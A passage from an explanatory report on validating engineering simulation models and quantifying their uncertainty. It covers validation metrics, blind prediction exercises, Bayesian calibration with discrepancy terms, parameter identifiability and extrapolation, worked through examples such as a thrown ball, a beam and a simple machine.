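The comparison for the ball in the first section shows very little about the model error. The simulated average was 6.35 m too far, and the uncertainties of 2.78, 5.89 and 2.01 m combine to 6.8 m. Even the narrower interval for the model error runs from about −0.5 m to 13.2 m. It includes both zero and the error of about 9 m that appeared once finer time steps had removed most of the numerical error. The Lisbon workshop describes such a model error as lying within the "noise level". Improving the physics is difficult at that point because nobody knows how much there is to correct.

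If engineers treat an input as fixed, any error in it becomes part of the model error. Treating the drag coefficient as fixed, for example, reduces u_input but leaves E unchanged. The formula fails if the same mistake affects both the simulated and the measured results. If the simulation and the processing of the measurements use the same wrong air density, S and D may shift in the same direction, and the mistake may largely cancel out of E. Adding the two uncertainties as if they were independent would then make the interval too wide. V&V 20 has a more elaborate procedure for such cases.

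Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020) emphasise in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that a validation result applies to one quantity under one set of conditions. How engineers apply it to other conditions is a separate question.

### How a poor experiment makes a model easier to pass

If this calculation is used as a test that accepts the model when E is smaller than u_val, more uncertain measurements make the test easier to pass, because they increase u_val. The table changes only the uncertainty of the data in the example.

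| Uncertainty of the data | u_val | Is E = 5 smaller than u_val? | 95% interval for the model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | No | −1.4 to 11.4 |
| 2 | 3.7 | No | −2.5 to 12.5 |
| 5 | 5.9 | Yes | −6.8 to 16.8 |
| 10 | 10.5 | Yes | −16.0 to 26.0 |

The model fails with the two better experiments and passes with the two worse ones, although neither the model nor the measured value has changed. A coarse grid or vague input estimates would have the same effect. The model could be wrong by 26 and still pass the worst experiment, so passing it is very weak evidence that the model is accurate.

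The solution is to compare the model error with a tolerance set in advance for the intended use, as in the National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012). If an error of up to 15 in either direction is acceptable, the engineer can require the whole 95 per cent interval to lie between −15 and 15. Under this requirement, the two better experiments support using the model and the two worse ones don't, so a modeller has a reason to want good data.

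In the table, reducing the data uncertainty from 2 to 0.5 barely narrows the interval, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the inputs. Money would be better spent on measuring the inputs than on better instruments for the experiment.

Romero (2020), of Sandia National Laboratories, raises a different objection to V&V 20 in *Relationships between ASME VV 10 & 20, AIAA CFD, and Real Space*. Romero argues that V&V 20 mixes uncertainty in the model with uncertainty in the experiment, which makes its result wider than necessary. An uncertain material property belongs to the model and will widen every later prediction made with it, whereas an error in a laboratory thermometer affects only that experiment. If the model's range of predictions already covers the measured value, Romero argues, engineers can keep using that range. This is a reasonable point about later use, but it makes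 the tolerance even more important, since a model with very uncertain inputs will give a range that covers almost any measurement.

### Comparing more than averages

V&V 20 was written mainly for a single true value. Real throws vary, however, and a model can get the average right and the variation wrong. Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg proposed the *area metric* in 2008 to take both into account. Roy and Oberkampf explain how it works. For each value x, the engineer finds the fraction of simulated results that are no larger than x, called F(x), and the same fraction of the measurements, Sₙ(x). The metric is the area between the two curves:

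d = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx

When there are equally many simulated and measured values, d is the average gap between them after both lists are sorted and paired in order. Suppose four measured throws go 11, 13, 15 and 17 m. If one model gives 10, 12, 14 and 16 m, every gap is 1 m, so d is 1 m. If another gives 9, 13, 15 and 19 m, the gaps are 2, 0, 0 and 2 m, so d is again 1 m, but a comparison of averages would find no error because both averages are 14 m.

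The example also illustrates one of Romero's criticisms, that very different mismatches can give the same value. If a window were 18 m away, the second model would wrongly predict that one throw in four reaches it, while the first would correctly predict that none do. Romero prefers to compare the statistic that matters for the decision, such as the 95th percentile.

With few measurements, the area metric is positive even for a perfect model. If the results follow a normal distribution that the model predicts exactly, the average value of d for a single measurement is about 1.1 standard deviations. Many complete systems are tested fewer than eight times, and even eight tests give a poor estimate of the spread. Romero reports that if engineers fit a normal distribution to eight tests and calculate the range that should contain 95 per cent of results, there is only about a 26 per cent chance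 that it covers the true range.

Another approach is to check whether the measurement is plausible under the model. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver and colleagues use the calibrated model, including its uncertainties, to calculate a probability distribution for the measurement. They find the smallest set of values that holds a given share of the probability, such as 95 per cent, and check whether the measurement falls inside it. In the worked example, a prediction of 105 with a standard deviation of 3.7 gives a 95 per cent *credible interval* of about 97.7 to 112.3, which includes the measured value of 100. Even if the model were right, a difference of 5 or more would happen about 18 per cent of the time.

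This test is useful when no rival model is available. But it has the same weakness as the comparison of E with u_val, because a model with a predicted interval from 0 to 200 will rarely fail. Engineers have to check the width of the interval as well as whether it contains the measurement.

### Why calibration data don't count twice

All these comparisons assume that the modeller hasn't already calibrated the model to the same measurements, as in the earlier example of the ball's drag coefficient. With few enough measurements, calibration guarantees agreement. For example, if a ball is thrown at 45 degrees without air resistance, the distance it travels is proportional to the square of its speed, and is 10.2 m at 10 metres per second and 40.8 m at 20. A modeller who wrongly assumes a straight-line relationship can choose the slope and starting point so that the line passes through both measurements.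 The error is then zero at both speeds, as it would be for any two measurements. Only a new throw can test the assumption. At 15 metres per second the ball goes 22.9 m, but the line gives 25.5 m, an error of 11 per cent.

Calibration can still provide evidence against a model when there are more data points than adjustable parameters. Oliver and colleagues note that engineers often find that no parameter values match the data within experimental uncertainty, which is a common sign that the equations are inadequate. However, a good fit may only show that the model is flexible.

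Data can lose their independence more gradually. If a team compares its model with a set of validation data, changes the equations, compares again and stops when the results agree, it has effectively calibrated the model to those data, even if it never ran a fitting program. NREL guarded against this by planning its comparison in two phases. The modellers would first predict all 20 cases blind, then receive a limited set of measurements, adjust their models and predict the same cases again. They also had to document their changes.

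### What happened when experts predicted blind

Thirty experts from 18 organisations took part in NREL's blind phase, using 19 modelling tools, and the results surprised them. The conditions were supposed to be easy at a wind speed of 7 metres per second, with the turbine facing the wind and the air flowing smoothly over the blades. Yet predictions of power ranged from 25 to 175 per cent of the measured value, and predictions of the force bending the blades ranged from 85 to 150 per cent. At 20 metres per second, where the flow had separated from most of the blade, the power predictions ranged from 30 to 250 per cent.

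Errors in the experiment probably don't explain the discrepancies, because the instruments were checked and the measured values often lay near the average of the predictions. The participants suspected that the discrepancies arose in the step from one level of the hierarchy to the next. They had all received the same description of the turbine, including several sets of wind-tunnel data for its blade section, but they had to choose which data to use and how to adapt them to a rotating, three-dimensional blade. Simms and colleagues left these choices open on purpose, because modellers face them in ordinary work. The spread in the predictions therefore measures the combined uncertainty of the modeller and the program, and not all of it can be attributed to the equations.

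One program did much better than the rest. It solved the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions and predicted the forces along the blade well even in extreme conditions. But it needed days of computer time and could handle only the simplest cases, with the turbine facing the wind. The programs are more than 25 years old, so the percentages don't show how accurate current programs are.

Sandia National Laboratories has run similar exercises on the tearing of metal. In each of the three Sandia Fracture Challenges, teams received test data on a metal and predicted how an unfamiliar part made from it would break. The first challenge showed that experimental results can be uncertain too. Kramer, Boyce and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* that three laboratories tested the steel part and found two crack paths. Some of the holes in the parts were slightly outside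 the machining tolerance, which was enough to change the path. No team had allowed for this. A single laboratory testing only a few parts might have reported one path as the correct answer.

In the second challenge, 14 teams predicted the tearing of a titanium alloy at two loading speeds. Eight predicted the behaviour up to the peak force to within 10 per cent of the experimental scatter, but the predictions of when cracks would start and what would happen next still differed widely. One team's forces were far off because it had added them up wrongly, a mistake unrelated to fracture.

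The third challenge concerned a 3D-printed stainless steel part with internal channels and a cavity. The 21 teams from 14 institutions had seven months. *The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) lists the force each team predicted as the part stretched. The last column is calculated from that list.

| Stretch | Measured force (average) | Range of the teams' main predictions | Teams within 10% of the measurement |
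|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 7.9 kN | 7.5 to 9.4 kN | 19 of 21 |
| 0.50 mm | 8.2 kN | 4.8 to 9.9 kN | 17 of 21 |
| 0.75 mm | 8.2 kN | 0.6 to 9.4 kN | 11 of 20 |
| 1.00 mm | 6.5 kN | 0.03 to 9.0 kN | 1 of 20 |

The teams predicted the force well while the metal was stretching but badly once it had begun to tear. A validation exercise that stopped at 0.5 mm would have made most of these models look good. All the teams predicted the correct crack path, so whether the models agreed with the experiment depends on which quantity is compared. Two teams stayed within the range of the experiments for the whole force curve. Neither was within 10 per cent of the average at 1.00 mm, but the real parts varied a good deal by then, so the range was wide. Matching the force did not ensure that a team also matched the local stretching of the surface.

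The teams had even more trouble predicting their own uncertainty. Twelve gave ranges as well as single values, but only three of the 40 ranges they submitted for these forces had a width within 10 per cent of the measured one. Kramer and colleagues found no single method that stood out among the more successful teams. They judge the results better than those of the earlier challenges, but each challenge used a different metal and shape, so some of the improvement may be due to an easier problem. The 21 predictions were not fully independent, since seven came from a university class whose teams had shared some information.

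The Second Uncertainty Quantification Challenge Problem for Aerodynamics, which featured at an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics forum in 2026, supplies scarce and imprecise measurements as part of the task. Entrants have to assess how well an aerodynamic program agrees with these measurements and how well it can predict. *VV&UQ framework*, part of the documentation for the software package PyUncertainNumber, describes one team's entry. The team uses intervals to represent uncertainty in the data, the inputs, the numerical solution and the model's equations, and adds an allowance for conditions outside those tested.

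## How is the uncertainty of a prediction worked out when the equations may be wrong?

The comparisons in the previous section needed a value for the uncertainty due to the inputs, such as the 5.89 m for the thrown ball. Engineers usually calculate it by *Monte Carlo propagation*. They describe each uncertain input with a probability distribution, draw a random value from each, run the program, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the inputs make the prediction.

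This calculation assumes that the equations are correct. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan complained in lecture slides titled *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) that applied mathematicians had developed good tools for propagating input uncertainty but had neglected how to decide what the input uncertainties are and how far reality may differ from the program's output even when the inputs are right.

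### A beam with an uncertain stiffness

Suppose a load bends a steel beam, and the deflection is proportional to the load divided by the stiffness of the steel. The deflection is 1 when the load is average and the stiffness is 200 gigapascals (GPa), so in general

deflection = (load / average load) × (200 / stiffness)

The load varies from day to day, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The stiffness is fixed, but the engineer knows only that it lies between 190 and 210 GPa. A door below the beam jams when the deflection exceeds 1.1.

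The variation in the load is aleatory and the doubt about the stiffness is epistemic, so the engineer can keep them apart by using two loops. The outer loop picks a stiffness, and the inner loop draws thousands of random loads for that stiffness. With enough draws, the results are:

| Stiffness | Average deflection | Standard deviation | Days on which the door jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 GPa | 1.053 | 0.053 | 18.4% |
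| 200 GPa | 1.000 | 0.050 | 2.3% |
| 210 GPa | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.1% |

The answer is a family of distributions, one for each possible stiffness, with average deflections from about 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value. The engineer can plot each distribution as a cumulative curve, which gives the fraction of days with a deflection no larger than each value. All the curves lie between those for 190 GPa and 210 GPa, and engineers call the region between these two a *probability box*, or p-box. In this p-box, the deflection that the beam stays below on 95 per cent of days is between 1.03 and 1.14 times the nominal value. A better measurement of the stiffness would narrow the box but would not make the curves steeper, because the load would still vary.

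Monte Carlo propagation is easy to apply, and its sampling error depends on the number of runs, not the number of inputs. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of the 2.3 per cent figure is about 0.15 percentage points. But a single run of a large simulator takes from minutes to months, according to O'Hagan, and 10,000 one-hour runs would take one computer more than a year. Engineers therefore often fit a fast statistical approximation, called an *emulator*, to a much smaller number of runs and sample from that instead. The emulator's error then adds to the uncertainty.

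### Which inputs matter?

*Sensitivity analysis* works out how much of the result's uncertainty comes from each input. The most common version divides up the variance, the square of the standard deviation. To use it on the beam, the engineer has to give the stiffness a probability distribution. If all values between 190 and 210 GPa are equally likely, the standard deviation is 20/√12, or 5.8 GPa, which is 2.9 per cent of the nominal stiffness. The load has a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The squares of these percentages are about 8.3 and 25, so the load accounts for 75 per cent of the variance and the stiffness for 25 per cent.

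The load's variation is aleatory, so the engineer need not study it first. If a test showed that the steel's stiffness was between 195 and 205 GPa, the estimate of how often the door would jam would narrow from between 0.1 and 18.4 per cent of days to between 0.5 and 7.4 per cent. The standard deviation of the deflection would fall by only about a tenth, so anyone who looked just at the overall variance would underestimate the value of the test.

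### One distribution or an interval?

There is a long-running dispute about whether an engineer who knows only the range of a quantity should turn it into a probability distribution. For the beam, this choice can determine whether the design passes. Suppose the client will accept jams on up to 5 per cent of days. If the engineer treats all stiffnesses in the range as equally likely, the average chance of a jam is 4.6 per cent and the design passes. It fails if the engineer keeps the interval, because the true figure could be as high as 18.4 per cent.

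O'Hagan favours a probabilistic approach, ideally a probability distribution for the true real-world value that includes every source of uncertainty. With a distribution, the client can weigh the price of a stiffer beam against the expected cost of jammed doors, which is hard to do with a range from 0.1 to 18.4 per cent. Intervals also become very wide when there are many inputs. If ten independent inputs can each shift a result by up to 5 per cent, the worst case is a shift of 50 per cent. But if all values within each range are equally likely, the total shift has a 95 per cent chance of being less than about 18 per cent.

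Reactor engineers used to reason from the worst case, setting the inputs of their accident calculations to extreme, unfavourable values. This left large safety margins, but Wu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters*, say it made the simulations considerably less accurate. An earlier paper from the same group says it also made nuclear power less economical. In the late 1980s engineers began to use realistic values with a calculated uncertainty instead, and the US regulator accepted this approach.

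Roy and Oberkampf are among those who prefer to keep the interval. The main argument for it is that a uniform distribution contains information that the engineer doesn't have. Suppose the stiffness of some new material could be anywhere from 100 to 300 GPa. If every stiffness is equally likely, there is a 50 per cent chance that it is below 200 GPa. But an engineer could just as well describe the material by its flexibility, which is 1 divided by the stiffness. If every flexibility is equally likely, the chance that the stiffness is below 200 GPa is 75 per cent. An engineer who knows only the range has no reason to prefer one description to the other.

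Averaging can also mislead the client, because the 4.6 per cent is an average over many possible steels and the building contains only one. If a builder uses the same steel in a thousand houses, either nearly all of them will have few jams or nearly all will have many.

Someone who favours probabilities can answer this last objection by keeping the two loops separate. If all stiffnesses in the range are equally likely, there is a 34 per cent chance that the door jams on more than 5 per cent of days. That figure is more informative than the average of 4.6 per cent, and few clients would accept the design after hearing it. The remaining disagreement is about whether the 34 per cent means anything. It does if the engineer has test results for similar steels, but if the range came only from a supplier's guarantee, the upper bound of 18.4 per cent is the safer guide, at least where failure is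 expensive.

Both sides need ranges for the inputs. Wu, Xie and colleagues report that engineers in reactor safety have mostly relied on expert opinion for these. The alternative is to work backwards from experiments to the inputs, which they call *inverse uncertainty quantification*. The international PREMIUM project tested this between 2012 and 2015 on the stage of a reactor accident when water floods back into the core. Participants from 16 institutions in 11 countries used German test data to estimate the uncertainty of the parameters in their programs, then checked the estimates blind against French tests. The results varied widely between programs and methods, mainly because the participants had no agreed procedure.

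### A term for the error of the equations

Working backwards has a more basic problem. The usual method looks for parameter values that explain the data apart from random measurement error, as if the equations were exactly right. In 2001 Marc Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a way of dropping this assumption in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. In O'Hagan's later notation, each observation z is a sum of three terms:

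z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

The first term, η(x, θ), is the model's output at the best parameter values. The experimenter sets or measures the conditions x, such as a ball's launch speed. The parameters θ, such as the drag coefficient, stay the same from one experiment to the next, and the experimenter can't measure them directly.

The *discrepancy* δ(x) is the difference that remains between the model and reality even with the best parameters. In this report's terms it is the model-form error, although in practice it also includes any numerical error the engineer hasn't removed. It depends on the conditions, so a model could be nearly right for slow throws and badly wrong for fast ones.

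The last term, ε, is measurement error. It differs each time, so averaging a hundred repeats of the same throw removes most of it. Averaging does not reduce δ(x), because the discrepancy is the same in every repeat.

The shape of δ(x) isn't known in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan represent it by a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves. The engineer specifies roughly how large the discrepancy might be and how quickly it might change with the conditions. A discrepancy measured at 20 metres per second is then strong evidence about the discrepancy at 21, but weak evidence about that at 50. Bayes' theorem combines these prior assumptions with the data to give a joint probability distribution for the parameters and the discrepancy. The original version also multiplied the model's output by a scale factor, as *Bayesian calibration of a numerical code for prediction* (2018)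 notes, but later versions often omit it.

Kennedy and O'Hagan considered their method better than ordinary fitting in two ways. They allowed for every source of uncertainty in the predictions, including the uncertainty left in the parameters after fitting, and they tried to correct the model where the data showed it to be inadequate. One of their examples used data from a release of radioactive material at Tomsk, in Siberia.

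The parameter value that gives the most accurate predictions may differ from the real physical value, as Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues (2018) point out in *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process*. They say modellers conventionally treat the two as the same because the real value can never be known. This is harmless for a tuning factor with no physical meaning, but it can be a serious mistake for a physical property, such as the strength of a material.

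### The simple machine

*Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) demonstrates the mistake with a made-up machine that turns effort x into work. The model is a straight line, βx, where β is the work produced per unit of effort without losses. The true value of β is 0.65. Friction and similar effects make the machine less efficient as the effort increases, so it produces 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). This is 0.59 units of work per unit of effort at x = 2, and 0.54 at x = 4.

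The table shows O'Hagan's estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets, for a modeller who ignores the discrepancy and fits a straight line through the origin. The distances from the true value are calculated from these figures.

| Measurements | β from efforts of 0.1 to 4 | Distance from 0.65 | β from efforts of 2 to 6 | Distance from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 3 standard deviations | 0.533 (0.023) | 5 standard deviations |
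| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 5 | 0.529 (0.011) | 11 |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 7 | 0.528 (0.007) | 17 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 (0) | – | 0.529 (0) | – |

The estimates are too low because the line is fitted to points where friction has already reduced the output. More measurements leave the error about the same size but shrink the stated uncertainty, so a modeller with 91 measurements will reject the true value much more firmly than one with 11. With efforts between 0.1 and 2, 31 measurements happen to give an almost correct estimate of 0.656, but 91 give 0.611. The curve is so slight that it takes a lot of data to notice, so the modeller might not realise that anything is wrong.

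Leaving out friction also makes the model's predictions wrong. At an effort of 6, the straight line predicts 3.39 units of work with a fitted β of 0.565, but the machine produces 3.00. With the true value of β, the line predicts 3.90, which is even further off. A correct parameter improves the prediction only if another part of the calculation accounts for friction.

A second example in O'Hagan's slides is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The model has roughly the right shape but the wrong formula for cooling. The real temperature peaks at 12.2 units at time 2.2. Fitted to 91 measurements from times up to 1, the model predicts a peak of 19.4 at time 5, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 for the temperature. Even when the measurements extend past the peak to time 4, the predicted peak of 11.85 is four standard deviations too low.

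What happens when the modeller adds a discrepancy term depends on what the modeller assumes about it. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, list the average estimates of β for the simple machine, using efforts between 0.2 and 4:

| Treatment of the discrepancy | 31 measurements | 61 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy could equally well be positive or negative | 0.535 | 0.533 |
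| Discrepancy with realistic prior knowledge | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| True value | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Adding the standard discrepancy term, which starts from an average of zero, gives an estimate at least as far from the truth as leaving the term out. But the stated uncertainty range is much wider and no longer shrinks around the wrong value as data accumulate, although in O'Hagan's plots the range still excludes the true value. Predictions within the range of the data, for example at an effort of 1.5, also become accurate and improve with more data.

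Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan added four conditions based on realistic knowledge. The discrepancy and its slope are zero at zero effort, and the slope is negative at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. This means that losses are negligible when the machine is barely working and grow as it works harder. An engineer who had never measured the friction could still be fairly confident of this. The conditions remove almost 90 per cent of the error left by ignoring the discrepancy. The estimate is still slightly too low, and the additional measurements don't improve it.

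### Why parameters and discrepancy trade off

Data constrain the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy, but not how that sum is divided between the two. For any value of β, some discrepancy curve makes the sum match reality exactly. The table shows this for two values of β.

| Effort | Actual work | With β = 0.65 | With β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.650 − 0.031 | 0.550 + 0.069 |
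| 2 | 1.182 | 1.300 − 0.118 | 1.100 + 0.082 |
| 4 | 2.167 | 2.600 − 0.433 | 2.200 − 0.033 |

Even an unlimited number of perfect measurements couldn't distinguish the two columns of the table, so statisticians call the parameter *not identifiable*. The standard method favors a low value because it treats small discrepancies as more likely than large ones, and β = 0.55 needs a correction of at most 0.08, whereas the true value needs one of 0.43. The extra conditions solve the problem because the slope of the actual curve at zero effort is β plus the slope of the discrepancy. If the discrepancy has zero slope there, the slope of the curve must be β.

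Statisticians have proposed several ways to make the division unique. Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, restricts the discrepancy to shapes that a small change in the parameters could not produce. Other researchers define the "true" parameter as the one that brings the model closest to reality on average. Li and Xiong point out that this definition works perfectly for tuning parameters but can give the wrong answer for physical ones. For the simple machine, it gives 0.566. They also discuss a model of a falling ball that leaves out air resistance, where the closest fit puts gravity at 7.4 metres per second squared although the true value is 10.

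Li and Xiong's own method requires the modeller to state the average discrepancy over some range of conditions. For the simple machine, assuming an average of zero over all efforts gives an estimate of 0.574. Assuming an average of zero only over efforts up to 1, where friction matters least, gives 0.629. The exact average, which nobody would know in practice, gives 0.650. Li and Xiong reasonably consider rough knowledge of the average easier to obtain than conditions on the slope of the discrepancy. But the accuracy of the estimate still depends on an assumption that the modeller can't check against the data.

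Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation is still commonly used. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* recommends a discrepancy term because it "helps prevent biased parameter estimates", but the simple machine example suggests that, without good prior knowledge, the term mainly prevents overconfidence. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) is more cautious, saying only that it is desirable for the discrepancy not to interfere with the rest of the calibration.

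The trade-off matters less for predictions within the range of the data, where any of the matching pairs can be used. Outside that range, the data no longer constrain the discrepancy, and the prediction reverts to the calibrated model alone. Wu, Kozlowski and colleagues therefore use the discrepancy when estimating the inputs but avoid extrapolating it to new conditions. Others place it inside the model's equations to extrapolate, such as Morrison (2019) in *Embedded discrepancy operators in reduced models of interacting species*.

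### Comparing several models

Another way to investigate model-form error is to run several models of the same system. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong. The 2026 review of mechanics mentions simulations of blood flow in the pulmonary artery, in which linear and nonlinear material models gave notably different predictions. Running only one of these models would not have revealed this uncertainty.

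Agreement between models is hard to interpret because they may share errors. Suppose five models each have an error with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error of the average prediction has a standard deviation of 10/√5, or about 4.5. But suppose all the modellers left out the same process, so that part of the error is common to all five models. If the shared part has a standard deviation of 8 and the separate part 6, each model's total error still has a standard deviation of √(64 + 36) = 10. Averaging reduces only the separate part, so the standard deviation for the average is √(64 + 36/5), or about 8.4. With a hundred such models, it would still be about 8.0.

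The disagreement between the models reflects only the part of the error that is separate for each model. An engineer who estimated the average's uncertainty from the spread of the five predictions would get 6/√5, or about 2.7, less than a third of the actual uncertainty.

The blind tests in the previous section include both separate and shared errors. Many of the errors in NREL's wind turbine comparison were probably separate, since the average prediction was often close. In the first Sandia Fracture Challenge, every team overlooked the same machining errors, so the spread of the predictions did not indicate the second crack path.

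A more formal method, *Bayesian model averaging*, weights each model by how well it accounts for the data. The weights add up to one, so in its basic form the method assumes that one of the models is right. If all the models omit friction, the straight line that fits the data least badly will still get the most weight. *Bayesian averaging of computer models with domain discrepancies* (2019), a nuclear physics paper, combines averaging with discrepancy terms and warns that mixing different kinds of data can greatly affect both the calibration and the averaging. Discrepancy terms allow for each model's imperfections, but they don't make the models' errors independent.

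Engineers can look for shared errors by comparing each model with the same measurements. If five teams fitted straight lines to the simple machine at efforts up to 4, they would all get a β of about 0.565. All five would then underpredict the work by about 0.05 at an effort of 1 and overpredict it by about 0.09 at an effort of 4. This pattern suggests that the models all leave out the same effect. At an effort of 10, where nobody has taken measurements, the five teams would agree on about 5.65 units of work, but the machine would produce only 4.33. Adding a model that includes friction might help them, whereas adding another straight line would not.

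## When can a model be trusted outside the conditions in which it was tested?

The straight-line models of the simple machine matched the measurements at efforts up to 4 but were badly wrong at 10. Engineers usually need predictions like the one at 10, for conditions they have not measured. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Todd Oliver, Gabriel Terejanu, Christopher Simmons and Robert Moser note that the quantity of interest is normally unobserved when the decision has to be made, and so ask "what entitles us to make such predictions?"

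A prediction can go beyond the tested conditions in three ways. It can use new input values, such as a higher furnace temperature. It can concern a new output, such as the heat escaping through the furnace wall when engineers have measured only the wall's surface temperature. Or it can involve a new mechanism, such as the melting of insulation. Evidence that supports a prediction for a new input may be worthless for a new output, and any method of assessing a prediction can fail when a new mechanism is involved.

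### Correcting one output does not correct another

Suppose the inside of a furnace wall is at 500°C and the air outside is at 20°C. Heat passes through the insulation and then from the outer surface into the air. Each stage has a thermal resistance, and the total resistance is their sum. In an engineer's model, the resistances are 0.9 and 0.1 square metres kelvin per watt, so a tenth of the 480-degree drop occurs between the surface and the air. The model therefore predicts a surface temperature of 68°C and a heat loss of 480/1.0 = 480 watts per square metre.

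The measured surface temperature is 80°C. A discrepancy term like Kennedy and O'Hagan's would add 12°C to the model's output to match this measurement. The table shows two possible causes of the error.

| | Resistance of insulation | Resistance at surface | Surface temperature | Heat loss per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 68°C | 480 W |
| Insulation conducts better than assumed | 0.70 | 0.10 | 80°C | 600 W |
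| Surface gives off heat less easily than assumed | 0.90 | 0.129 | 80°C | 467 W |

The correction is 12 degrees under both explanations, but the heat loss is 25 per cent higher than the model predicts under one and 3 per cent lower under the other. More measurements of the surface temperature wouldn't show which explanation is right, even at other furnace temperatures, because under both, an eighth of the temperature drop always occurs at the surface.

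Oliver and colleagues express the general problem in two equations. If y is the observed quantity, q the quantity of interest and u the model's solution, then

y = Y(u) + δ_y and q = Q(u) + δ_q

Engineers can use measurements of y to calibrate the first discrepancy, but they have no measurements of q with which to calibrate or test the second. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of quantities deep inside a system, where engineers can't place sensors.

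A correction to a model's output is a weak basis for predictions at new input values, because the data constrain the correction only within the range they cover. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) therefore presents a method that aims to recover a more physically meaningful parameter. The method did well in a validation test at high temperatures.

### Putting the error where it arises

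Oliver and colleagues propose a six-step procedure that moves the error term inside the model. Models of physical systems usually combine a theory that nobody doubts in the situation at hand, such as conservation of energy, with less reliable *embedded models*, such as a law for how well insulation conducts heat.

1. Write down the reliable theory as R(u, τ; r) = 0. Here u is the solution, such as the temperatures throughout the wall, and r describes the situation, such as the wall's thickness. The theory also needs a quantity τ that it can't supply, in this case the flow of heat through the insulation.
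2. Supply τ from an embedded model with its own error term, τ = τₘ(u; θ) + εₘ. The parameters θ include the conductivity. The error term εₘ is a probability distribution, and its form should reflect what engineers know about the weaknesses of the embedded model.
3. Calculate both the observed quantity and the quantity of interest from these equations, with the error term inside.
4. Calibrate θ and εₘ with measurements of the observed quantity.
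5. Check whether all the measurements, including some not used for calibration, are plausible results of the model with its uncertainties.
6. Work out whether those checks tested the things on which the quantity of interest depends. Oliver and colleagues call this *predictive assessment*. If the answer is yes, make the prediction.

If the engineer has good reason to attribute the error to the insulation, the measured 80°C implies a resistance of 0.70, and the same equations give a heat loss of 600 watts. The surface temperature is then evidence about the heat loss, because both depend on the insulation. But if the error came from the surface, the predicted heat loss is 29 per cent too high.

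The central condition is that each embedded model stays within the range of conditions for which engineers have calibrated and tested it, even if the system as a whole is new. Suppose the next furnace uses the same insulation, but twice as thick. Nobody has measured such a wall, but all its insulation is still between 20 and 500°C. The insulation's resistance is 1.4, the total resistance is 1.5, and the predicted heat loss is 320 watts. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a building. The full model depends on the building's layout and loads, but the law for the stresses in the material depends only on local conditions, such as how far the material has stretched and how warm it is. The engineer can run the simulation and then check where these conditions went outside the tested range.

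This check requires a known range, which engineers often don't have. Reactor codes combine balance equations for mass, momentum and energy with laws for exchanges such as heat transfer between metal and steam. The developers of each law studied its accuracy in a particular experiment. According to Wu and colleagues, someone who uses the code under other conditions no longer knows how accurate the law is.

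An embedded error term can't represent every kind of error. *Embedding Model-form Uncertainty in Probabilistic Calibration of Digital Twins for Bridges* (2026) places the uncertainty in the heat exchange at the bridge's boundaries, and the model propagates it to other places, times and quantities. Any mismatch that no value of the embedded parameters can reproduce goes into a noise term. The method also remains limited to the domain that the observations cover.

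Morrison argues that varying a model's existing parameters may not imitate the effects of missing physics. More than 50 chemical species take part when methane burns, but engineers' models often include only five to ten. For equations of this general type, Morrison adds a term that represents the effect of the missing species on the rest. The term must obey physical constraints, such as conservation laws, and Morrison calibrates it across many scenarios so that it is less likely to fit only one of them.

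### A spring, a mass and a warm damper

Oliver and colleagues demonstrate their procedure with simulated data. A mass is attached to a spring and a damper, a fluid-filled device that resists motion. Someone pulls the mass 4 units to one side and lets go. The engineer has measurements of the position at eight later times, for masses of 1 and 2, and has to predict the highest speed of a mass of 5, so both the input (the mass) and the output (speed instead of position) are new.

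The reliable theory is Newton's second law. The embedded models give the spring's force as k times the displacement and the damper's force as c times the speed. The spring law is correct, but the damper law is wrong because c changes with the temperature of the fluid, which warms up as the damper moves. The conclusions the engineer can draw depend on how much of this they know.

**The engineer trusts both laws.** Calibration with the lighter mass gives a k of about 2.95, close to the true value of 3, and a c of about 0.8. The calculated positions are nearly right, but the measurements have a standard deviation of only 0.01. At several points in time, the gap between the observed and calculated positions is so large that its probability under the model is about one in a million or less. The model therefore fails validation even against the data used to calibrate it. The errors are small, but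 the engineer can't explain them, so can't predict how large they will be for a mass of 5.

The engineer knows that the damper law is wrong, but not why. According to Oliver and colleagues, letting the damping coefficient c vary at random, with a spread wide enough to cover the data, is not enough for extrapolation, because the engineer has no reason to expect the same spread with a heavier mass.

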